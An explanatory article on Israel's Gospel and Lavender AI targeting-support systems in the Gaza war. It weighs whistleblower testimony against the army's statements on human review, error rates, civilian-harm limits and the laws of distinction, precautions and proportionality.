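# Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems in the Gaza war as evidence on AI-enabled warfare

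## What was reported about Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are two Israeli military software systems that became publicly known during the war in Gaza. Gospel suggests buildings and other objects as possible military targets. According to intelligence officers who used it, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The army calls Lavender a database. As reported, both are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and make suggestions to the people who decide, unlike weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

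The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that Gaza's health authorities put the Palestinian dead at more than 73,000 by September 2026. People disagree sharply about the software's part in that toll. They also disagree about whether the officers who approved its suggestions exercised real judgment, and whether producing targets so quickly changed how armies fight.

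The argument involves three rules from the laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. An officer who cannot tell whether a man is a fighter has a problem of distinction and precautions, but even an officer who is sure has a problem of proportionality if he expects the bomb to kill the man's neighbours too.

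### The shortage of targets

An army's target bank is its stock of targets already identified and ready to be attacked. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call on 30 November 2023, cites intelligence sources who said that the air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, had run out of targets of military value in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In October 2023 the stock ran down faster. According to The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, published in December 2024, the army used up much of a prewar database of vetted targets within days, then adopted an unproven system that used AI to find new ones.

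*The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", had already proposed using a machine to produce more targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, and five sources in the unit confirmed this to him (Abraham 2024, *'Lavender'*). Y.S. called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He wrote that however many people an army assigns to the work, they cannot produce enough targets per day in a war. He wanted a machine that would search phone contacts, social media, photographs and battlefield information and produce "tens of thousands of targets", with people still deciding whether to attack.

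The two bottlenecks differ because finding targets is a search through data, which computers do well, while approving a target requires someone to apply distinction and proportionality to it. If the search speeds up and no approvers are added, each approver has less time per target.

### Gospel

In 2019, two years before the book appeared, the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to speed up target production with AI. Gospel became publicly associated with this effort in November 2023, when +972 and Local Call published the accounts of seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community.

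These sources said Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends sites to bomb in real time. Its automatic recommendations include attacks on the private homes of suspected operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Senior Hamas officials mostly go into the tunnels when a war starts, but the software let the army find the houses of relatively junior men. One former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory" that prized quantity over quality. He said a person reviews each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the new division, said that staff followed a checklist without time to examine any target in depth, and that managers judged them by how many targets they generated.

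The best-known number in the investigation came from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the army. He had told the Israeli outlet Ynet earlier in 2023 that "this machine", once activated, generated 100 new targets every day, whereas the army had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. Annualized, that is about 730 times the earlier rate. But Kochavi was talking about an eleven-day operation in May 2021, not the war that began in 2023, and he compared days of intense fighting with whole years that included long quiet periods. By "machine" he also seems to have meant the whole division, with its hundreds of staff as well as its AI tools, so the figure does not measure what Gospel does alone.

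The senior officer in charge of the target bank told the *Jerusalem Post* in 2023 that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. The army's spokesperson publicly described Gospel on 2 November 2023 as a way to produce targets "at a fast pace", so the system's existence is not known only from leaks. The following month, Brumfiel (2023) reported the army's account for the American broadcaster NPR in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*.

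Besides software, +972 Magazine named two causes of the destruction: wider permission to bomb targets that were not distinctly military, and looser limits on expected civilian deaths. Its sources sorted the army's targets into conventional military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, operatives' homes, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that the army struck mainly to put pressure on the population. A program that proposes homes faster leads to more bombed homes only where commanders have already agreed to bomb homes.

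Five of the sources also said that each file on a private home included a collateral damage estimate, known in Hebrew military shorthand as NAZA, which was the number of civilians the army expected a strike to harm. Commanders set a general limit on this number. When the order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer. In one case, the sources said, the command knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to assassinate a single top Hamas commander.

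### How Lavender scored people

+972 and Local Call published Abraham's second investigation on 3 April 2024. It drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender marks people, while Gospel marks buildings.

The army needed Lavender because of a change in policy. In earlier wars it reserved the label "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was allowed to kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before approving such a killing, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. That was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army extended the label to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior members it had never routinely tracked. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," said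 a senior officer whom Abraham identifies only as B.

The officers' description of the scoring fits closely with the explanation that the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak gave to the German site netzpolitik.org (Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*). Put together, the accounts give this sequence:

1. The army gathers data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance. Rehak lists phone locations, communications, video and drone footage, payments, movements and family relations.
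2. Analysts feed in the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as examples.
3. The software finds characteristics that the examples share, and measures how closely everybody else resembles them. Y.S., who never mentions Lavender by name, suggested signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones every few months.
4. It turns the resemblance into a rating from 1 to 100 for almost every resident.
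5. People choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. Developers train an ordinary classifier on confirmed examples of each category, which here would be militants and civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, they have confirmed examples only of militants, plus many people whose status nobody has established. The software is therefore never trained on verified cases of people who resemble militants in the data but are not. A rating of 80 places someone high in a ranking by resemblance to the confirmed militants. It could be read as an 80% chance of membership only if somebody had checked how many people with that rating are members.

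The officers described errors that would be expected from such a method. They said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Some of these errors may have come from the training examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. Including civil servants in the training examples would raise the scores of other people who communicate like them.

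The length of the list depends on the threshold. Write N(t) for the number of residents with a rating of at least t. Lowering t can only add names, and every added name belongs to someone who resembles the known militants less than those already listed. In a population of 2.3 million a small move can add a great many. If 1% of residents had ratings in the band between an old threshold and a new, lower one, the change would put 23,000 more people on the list without a single new piece of intelligence about any of them. (The 1% is an illustration; the actual distribution of ratings is secret.)

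B. said that officers worked under constant pressure for more targets, and that they lowered the threshold for attack on days when too few people had a high enough rating. He said the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". Four of the six officers said it peaked at 37,000. That is about 1.6% of Gaza's population, and more than the roughly 30,000 members that Israel attributed to Hamas in 2023, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad. The figure is the number of people marked at one threshold, not the number the army attacked or killed.

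Some on-the-record evidence supports the anonymous accounts of the basic method. In 2023 an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. He said the system was first used in May 2021, but Abraham's sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war, so he may have been describing an earlier system.

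### From a name to a strike

The officers said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, although, according to the officers, it knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

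The officers agree that the only remaining check on junior suspects was to confirm that the target was a man. The military wings have no women, so a female voice on the line suggested a mistake. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". The 20 seconds is his estimate of his own routine, which may not have been typical of a large organisation. The army rejects the whole description and says that an analyst must examine every target independently.

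Next the army had to find the person. Its surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, and tracking programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch (2024) described one of these programs, Where's Daddy?, more guardedly, as a tool that "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular location. According to the officers, the army entered several thousand names into the programs in the first two weeks, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October, and some weeks later it entered everyone Lavender had marked. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

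An alert of this kind is reliable only if the target still has the phone linked to him, and people in Gaza changed and lent phones all the time. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Delay added to the risk. The New York Times found that the army sometimes struck several hours after last locating a target.

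Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save expensive guided ones, and that an unguided bomb usually brought down the whole building. The decision to strike therefore depended on the collateral damage estimate and the limit on civilian deaths at the time. One source said the limit for a junior operative was 20 civilians in the first weeks, and another said 15. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five, and later rose again. At five, B. said, attacks were very difficult because the army could not strike a house when the whole family was home. Two of the sources said that in the past the army had authorised no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. For a battalion or brigade commander, it approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions.

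The ceiling on expected civilian deaths works as a second threshold, because raising it from five to 20 allows attacks on many targets already on file, even if no new ones have been found. The officers also said the army applied the same ceiling to all suspected junior militants, without weighing each man's importance against the expected deaths.

This part of the Lavender story has the best outside support. The *New York Times* investigation also found that, within hours of the Hamas attack, the army had allowed strikes on relatively low-level Hamas members to endanger up to 20 civilians, according to a summary by Airwars, a London-based monitor whose casualty data the newspaper used. The newspaper found that the army often estimated how many civilians were at risk with a crude statistical model, which drew mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood instead of surveillance of the particular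 building. The true number of people inside could therefore be well above 20 even when the estimate was within the limit.

### What NAZA added

The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Over three years, the directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers, and all appear anonymously. Many more witnesses had now spoken than in 2023 or 2024, but the directors explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had published some of the testimony almost at once, in reports for +972, Local Call and the *Guardian*.

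Officers told the directors about an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. Balmer reported that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to set off an airstrike. This resembles the 2024 account of Where's Daddy?, except that the signal here is overheard speech. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike. If he is right, the army sometimes had far better information about who was in a house than its neighbourhood model could provide.

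The most contested allegation is that the army approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. "Sometimes it can be 500 NAZA," Abraham told Reuters, and he spoke of whole neighbourhoods destroyed. The army calls the claim completely false and says that nobody can independently verify the interviewee's service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The number is an estimate made before a strike, not a count of the dead. It is much higher than the "more than 100" reported in the Lavender investigation, though +972's sources had already spoken in 2023 of hundreds of expected deaths for one commander. More than one source therefore supports the general claim that commanders accepted very high estimates for very senior targets, but the figure of 500 has much less support.

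*NAZA* also argues for its directors' conclusion that the killing of civilians was premeditated and intentional. The directors chose not to dwell on their witnesses' motives, to keep attention on the victims. That choice is defensible for a film, but it makes the testimony harder to assess, since some witnesses spoke out of guilt and others, by the directors' own account, out of professional pride.

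### How far the sources go

The seven sources from 2023, the six from 2024 and the 24 in the film may include some of the same people, so adding them up could overstate the evidence. All are anonymous. They say they fear retaliation, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check what post each witness held or how much he could see from it. Shapiro (2026) reported in the *Jewish Chronicle* article *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the army has pressed this point against the film, saying its witnesses were not fully qualified to testify.

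Much of the reporting also depends on Abraham, who wrote both investigations, co-directed the film, and decided with his editors whom to believe. The *Guardian* is less of a second check than its prominence suggests, because +972 shared the officers' accounts of Lavender with it, as Fortune (2024) noted, and the newspaper later helped to produce *NAZA*. In 2024 the *Guardian* separately obtained the army's statement that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, which The Conversation quotes. The *New York Times* investigation is a more useful comparison, and it matches Abraham's on the exhausted target bank, the turn to AI and the ceiling of 20.

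The public has no access to either program. Kochavi, Y.S. and "Col. Yoav" publicly described what such systems were for and roughly how they worked, but only the anonymous witnesses described how officers used Lavender after 7 October, including the sample check and the shifting threshold. Woodcock and Rehak can explain what a system of the reported design would do, but they cannot confirm the design. Rehak credits journalists, including those at +972, for what he knows about the data that went into the system.

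## What the Israeli army says the systems do

The Israeli army, formally the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), says that Gospel and Lavender help analysts work through intelligence, that people identify every target, and that a commander decides on every strike. It has made this case mainly in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, a longer explanation issued that June and last updated on 19 October 2026, and a rebuttal of *NAZA* on 1 October 2026. If the army is right, Abraham's sources mistook a research aid for a target list and thought the start of a long process was the whole process.

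### What each tool does

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) says that Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look into physical objects that seem more likely than others to have a military link to an armed group. It says the analyst must examine each suggestion independently, going back to the underlying sources, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. +972's sources also said that the software recommends targets and people review them, so the two accounts of Gospel differ mainly on how much time the reviewers had.

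The two accounts of Lavender differ much more. The army calls it a general-purpose database that organises and connects information about members of armed groups, and says that staff regularly update it and verify its data. It also says that finding a person in the database is not enough to make him a target. In the April 2024 statement, the army also denied having any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one.

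The army spokesman Nadav Shoshani compared Lavender to databases in other militaries and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) reported his remarks but found the distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, which in effect makes a database of suspected members a list of potential targets. The army would answer that an analyst still has to confirm the suspicion.

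How much protection that gives depends on which of two rules an analyst follows. The first, that neither tool may be the *sole* basis for a target, is weak, since an officer who listened for a male voice before approving a name technically had a second basis. The second, which requires an independent examination of the intelligence, is far more demanding, and Abraham's sources say they stopped applying it to junior suspects.

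The army also argues that the tools make errors less likely because they show analysts the most relevant and recent sources. In a statement to the *Washington Post*, which Ynet quoted, it said the tools had if anything "minimized collateral damage". This is plausible for an analyst who has time to read what the software finds, but the army gave no error rates with or without the tools.

### From suggestion to strike

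A military official gave the most detailed outline of the approval procedure in September 2026, in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). It has seven stages:

1. **Intelligence analysis.** Analysts gather and cross-reference sources. Gospel and Lavender belong here.
2. **Verification.** A different intelligence officer checks the material and decides whether to designate the target.
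3. **Operational planning.** Staff from outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the intended effect.
4. **Legal review.** Independent military lawyers assess the plan, and can impose conditions or send it back.
5. **Command decision.** An operational commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. **Real-time assessment.** Staff check new surveillance or intelligence just before the attack, and can change or cancel it.
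7. **Post-strike review.** A separate unit assesses the outcome.

The IDF says its procedures require a separate proportionality assessment for every strike, using all the information reasonably available, and prohibit approving strikes by category. It told the *New York Times* that its directives impose restrictions beyond those in the laws of war.

There is some evidence that the later stages do stop strikes. In Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, defence officials said that reviewers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets over proportionality or because hostages might be present, and that any officer in the process could object. They spoke during Operation Gideon's Chariots, an offensive that began in May 2025. They did not say how many targets the reviewers approved, and one of them mentioned "strengthened oversight mechanisms", so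 the figure is weak evidence of how review worked in October 2023.

The procedure also seems better suited to catching excessive civilian harm than mistaken identity. From the third stage on, staff mostly ask how to attack a target, whether the attack would be lawful and how much it would harm civilians. The outline does not require them to recheck whether the man is a militant. A lawyer could ask to see the evidence, and last-minute surveillance might show something odd, but otherwise staff have to catch the error in the two earlier intelligence stages. A former senior military official said in an NZ Herald investigation that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or AI systems had produced the intelligence, so leaders who wanted to treat AI findings with more caution could not identify them from the reports.

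### The army's answer to *NAZA*

The rebuttal of October 2026 is mostly about civilian deaths. The army said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza in which it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number", according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said its binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. One person in the film gives such figures as 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The army also said its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

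The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that a witness might have reported such numbers in good faith. An analyst may see a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assume that the strike went ahead on that basis, without knowing that planners later lowered the number by narrowing the target, changing the weapon or the timing, or using new evacuation data. The official thought the fixed numbers were thresholds above which a more senior commander has to authorise a strike, and that the witness had mistaken them for permitted death tolls.

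The second explanation is good but incomplete. Suppose a commander may approve strikes with estimates of up to 20 and must send anything higher to a general. An analyst would see files up to 20 go through quickly and higher ones stall, and would call 20 the limit. The analyst would be wrong if the commander weighed each file and turned down those where the target was unimportant, because the number would then only determine who had to sign. But if the commander approved nearly all the files up to 20, the number worked as a permission, whatever the directive called it.

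The army's broadest objection is that the witnesses were intelligence staff who saw only the first stages. Mark Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in the *Jewish Chronicle*, applies this to Abraham's remark that officers who hear babies crying "still order another strike". Zlochin replies that intelligence officers do not order strikes, and that the directors acknowledge most of their witnesses worked "behind screens". He also cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who took part in strike discussions during the war. Miron has disputed the film under his own name, while none of its witnesses has spoken under theirs.

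The *Guardian*, which helped produce the film, rejected this description on the day of the rebuttal. It said the participants included people involved in operations and final authorisation, as Zlochin acknowledges. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response") that the *Guardian* also cited classified documents and more than 100 sources. It is not clear how many of the 24 witnesses took part in final decisions. That number matters a great deal for the claims about what commanders approved, but much less for the claims about Lavender, because first-stage staff would know best how long an analyst looked at a name and where the team set the threshold.

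Defenders of the army also object to the film's premise. They argue that the law requires an army to estimate civilian deaths before a strike, and that Western militaries make the same kind of estimate. Zlochin reports that Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped to develop the Israeli process, said its purpose was to reduce deaths by changing weapons, warning residents or cancelling the strike. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026), the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott gives the example of a building with another building on one side and open ground on the other, where the direction of the attack changes who is in danger. The article also notes that one of Abraham's own sources said in 2024 that bombing remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

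These points are fair, and they show that the estimate is not sinister in itself. But they do not address the officers' main complaint, which was that commanders set the acceptable number very high. The *Jerusalem Post* article concedes that the more important dispute is about the limits and the reliability of the estimates.

The army has a stronger complaint about fairness. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army said that the film's directors did not put their allegations to it before publication and refused it a copy afterwards, so it had to rely on press coverage, the directors' statements and a representative who attended a screening. It also said that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. These details might expose a witness, but without them the army cannot look up a strike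 and show that the witness is wrong. The army's own evidence is no easier to check, because the army summarises its directives without publishing them.

### Comparing the accounts

| Question | Officers' account | Army's account | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely did analysts check a name? | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | An independent examination of every target | Logs of which sources each analyst opened, and for how long |
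| What was Lavender's list? | Names that officers treated as already decided | A database, with no confirmed targets in it | The order that approved its use about two weeks into the war |
| Did commanders apply fixed limits? | Yes, such as 15 or 20 civilians for a junior operative | No, they assessed each strike | The orders in force, and rejection rates above and below each number |
| Did anyone approve a strike with 500 expected deaths? | Yes | No, nor anything close | The first and final estimates in the strike file, with the approval |
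| Does software predict who is a militant? | Yes, with a rating from 1 to 100 | No | Lavender's data fields and the documentation of any rating model |

The army's and the officers' accounts of the 20-second check can both be true, because the army is describing what its rules require and the officers are describing what they did. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reached much the same conclusion in *Expedient or Reckless?* in April 2024. He noted that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second check, and suggested that under the pressure of the first weeks, tools the army had designed to help analysts became a way to validate targets. He also claimed that the tools served collective revenge, but the speed of the reviews cannot establish motive.

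This reconciles the two accounts only in part, because the officers say the army itself gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. That would make the short check a policy rather than a lapse. Written approval would contradict the army's account of its directives. If a commander gave the approval orally, the directives may have stayed formally in force while everyone worked to a different standard.

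Staffing records would also help. The army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that ten lawyers were available at a time, which would allow 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. Zlochin says that around 100 lawyers were at work within hours of the Hamas attack. If half of them were on duty at once, the figure would be 83 minutes. Many of these targets probably came from the prewar target bank and had already been through some vetting. Cox, a former military lawyer, commented on Elliott's article that armies do not always have a lawyer review every target file, although the official's outline includes legal review with no stated exceptions.

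The denial about 500 deaths could be true even if a witness saw that number in an early estimate, but not if a commander approved it. Denying "anything close" to 500 also does not necessarily cover the estimates of more than 100 deaths that Abraham's sources reported for strikes on battalion and brigade commanders.

### Does the army try to predict who is a militant?

The army's account on this question conflicts with what one of its own officers, "Col. Yoav," said publicly in a 2023 lecture. The *Guardian* reported on the lecture in April 2024, the same month as the army's denial. Israeli outlets had covered it when it was given, before anyone had reason to make it fit a story about Lavender.

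According to The Jerusalem Post, the colonel said that before ranking anyone, his unit starts with known groups, maps their close contacts and calculates relevant features. Feedback from intelligence officers then improves the algorithm, he said. He said these methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021, including at least two Hamas commanders. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system "operating today" that locates dangerous people from a list of previously incriminated ones. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

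Ynet reported the lecture slightly differently, in a way that supports the army's case. It said the system picked out leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". Software that sorts known militants by importance does not need to predict whether anyone is a militant. The colonel's remarks about contacts and new targets better fit a search for unknown people, but an analyst could also use contacts to find the leaders of a known group.

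The army might also have retired the system before April 2024, or it might not count a ranking as a prediction if a person makes the final identification. The second would be an unusual use of the word "prediction", because rating people by their likeness to known militants is an attempt to predict who else is one, even if an officer later overrules the rating. The investigation in the NZ Herald likewise describes Lavender as using a percentage score to predict membership. On the available evidence, the April 2024 denial is probably wrong as a statement about the army's tools in general.

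The army's later statements are easier to defend. In the June 2024 explanation and the seven points of October 2026, it denies that AI independently selects targets, but does not repeat its earlier claim that it uses no AI system to predict who is a terrorist. The narrower denial would still be true if a program rated people and an officer made the decision.

None of this proves that Lavender is the system the colonel described. Another program could calculate the ratings and Lavender could only store them. In that case, "database" would be accurate, and the officers' account of how they used it could be too. A list of Lavender's data fields from October 2023 would show whether it held a rating for each person, and the model's documentation would show where the rating came from.

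## Whether human review was real judgment, and whether it was lawful

An officer who approves a target exercises judgment only if he could realistically have decided otherwise. He needs to see the evidence against the person, have time to weigh it, and be free to refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sets a similar test, requiring that a decision-maker have training, information, time and procedures. Even in the harshest accounts of Gospel and Lavender, someone approves each target, so a person's presence alone is little evidence of real judgment.

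Critics worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cites a mammography study in which AI suggestions led doctors to wrong diagnoses, and research showing that the risk grows when time is short. Andersin also argues, in the Lieber Institute post *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's thinking and make him less able to question a recommendation.

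The 20-second check that officers described for junior suspects required too little evidence and allowed too little time for real judgment. Officers did not have to open the raw intelligence, and 20 seconds is enough to listen to a voice but not to compare sources. Andersin quotes an Israeli official who said in 2023, before the war, that a target took minutes to produce, "with a few more minutes for human review", which is much longer than the reported check.

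Officers' freedom to refuse is harder to assess. Defence officials say any officer in the process could object. But Abraham's sources said the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". An officer who has not seen the evidence also has little basis for objecting.

Lack of time does not fully explain the short check either. An officer who reviewed 50 names a day at 20 seconds each would finish in 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow almost ten minutes per name. He may have had plenty of other work, such as tracking the men already on the list, but given these figures, it seems that somebody decided the check could be short.

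Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. A biased reviewer believes he is checking, but the officer called B. knew that he added nothing. Human Rights Watch gives Lavender as an example of automation bias. But if the short check was army policy, training officers to be more sceptical would not have changed it.

### How many people Lavender marked wrongly

If Lavender was right about 90% of the 37,000 people it marked at its peak, it was wrong about 3,700. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or less than three eight-hour shifts for a team of ten. The check would catch wrongly marked women but miss every misidentified man, and many of the errors that officers described probably involved men.

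Andersin describes the 3,700 as people "unlawfully targeted", explicitly assuming that the army attacked everyone on the list, but none of the officers said that it did. The 3,700 is an estimate of how many people the army wrongly exposed to attack, and how many of them it killed is unknown.

The estimate also depends on what "90% accurate" means. Suppose Gaza had 30,000 militants among 1.1 million adults, and Lavender correctly classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else. It would correctly mark 27,000 people as militants, but it would also mark 10% of the other 1.07 million adults, or 107,000 people. About four out of five of the 134,000 people on the list would not be militants.

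Since the reported list had 37,000 names, the 90% is probably the share of marked people whom Lavender identified correctly. That fits the officers' account of the test, in which staff checked a sample of people the system had selected. Marking 3,700 people wrongly out of 1.07 million would be an error rate of about 0.35%, so a system can be right about more than 99% of civilians and still put thousands of them on a target list.

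If 90% of the names were right, Lavender correctly identified 33,300 people, which is still more than Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but the staff who checked the sample may also have counted loosely affiliated people as correct results. If they did, the list contained more than 3,700 people whom the army could not lawfully attack.

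The size of the sample matters less than how staff chose it. With 300 people in the sample, ordinary chance would put the true number of errors somewhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. But a sample taken at one threshold says little about the names that a lower threshold adds. If the 90% held for the first 20,000 names, and only 70% of the next 17,000 were right, the list would contain 7,100 errors, nearly twice the usual estimate. (These figures are illustrative, as the sample's exact size and the error rates at each threshold are not public.)

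### Distinction

Much of the relevant law is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined the treaty, but the basic duties of distinction, precautions and proportionality also bind states as customary law.

The army may lawfully attack a junior member of Hamas's military wing despite his low rank. A police officer or civil servant who works for the Hamas government is generally a civilian, and loses protection only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. Andersin argues that software will struggle with this distinction because it depends on what a person did and in what circumstances, while the software finds correlations. Similarly, facial recognition can help establish who a man is, but not whether anyone may lawfully attack him.

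The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that Lavender works against this presumption by treating people as suspect because of their behaviour and contacts, even when they have done nothing unlawful. Andersin cites a 2021 assessment which found that the army lacked data to train its algorithms to recognise what is *not* a target.

In their June 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm*, Woodcock and Rehak reached the harsher conclusion that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. If the threshold marks civilians as targets, it will keep doing so for as long as the army uses it, however conscientious the program's operators are.

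An attack breaches the rule of distinction if the attacker has not adequately resolved doubt about whether the target is a civilian. Scoring a population does not in itself breach the rule, though it may well violate people's privacy. An analyst could treat a high score as a reason to investigate, presume that the man is a civilian, and look for proof that he is not. Nobody does this if the army adopts the list as it stands. The list's average accuracy is also a poor guide to any one person on it. People near the top might be militants 99% of the time and people just above the threshold 60% of the time, and an officer who sees only that a name is on the list cannot tell which group it belongs to.

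### Precautions

An attacker must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military one. Wolf (2025) applies this duty to Lavender most carefully, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, using the press reports as an illustration without accepting that they are accurate. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake: deciding which group the army may attack, choosing how to recognise the group's members, classifying each person, and finding him.

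Errors at the last stage are easy to overlook. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. In Gaza, the Israeli army could correctly classify a man as a militant and still bomb his brother if the brother now had his phone. The estimate of 3,700 excludes such errors because it covers only people whom Lavender misclassified.

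Wolf reads "feasible" as a comparison, so an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or militants who escape. Measuring the rate of false positives is the natural first precaution, because without it nobody can tell what further checks would achieve. According to the officers, the army did this when it tested the sample. Checking that a target was male also counts as a precaution in Wolf's scheme, because it adds a test by a person.

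But once the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong, it had a strong reason to check each name for longer. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. That delay would have mattered in wartime, and some militants would have moved before anyone reached their files. But without longer checks, up to 3,700 wrongly marked people and whoever lived with them were at risk. The army could also have started with the men it considered most dangerous. Killing any one junior suspect offered only a small military advantage, so it is difficult to see why a longer check was not feasible in those cases.

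The army's best answer is that October 2023 was an emergency. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create time pressure by choosing an AI-enabled method and then use that pressure to excuse skipped precautions. This seems right for most of the junior suspects, because although Hamas's attack on 7 October forced Israel to respond quickly, the army decided to pursue every junior member at once.

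Precautions also include choosing a time and method of attack that reduce harm to civilians. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the army bombed suspects at home "as a first option" because it was easier. Human Rights Watch accepts that attacking a militant at home is not automatically illegal, but Wolf observes that choosing this location would appear to maximise civilian harm. The army could reply that it had no other way of finding many of these men, but even then it had to ask whether the attack was worth carrying out.

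### Proportionality

Andersin argues that no predetermined number of civilian deaths can settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the number leaves out the military advantage. Fifteen expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a commander about to launch an offensive but plainly excessive in an attack on a storeroom guard. Whether commanders weighed expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each junior suspect depends on whether the reported limits authorized strikes or only determined who had to approve them.

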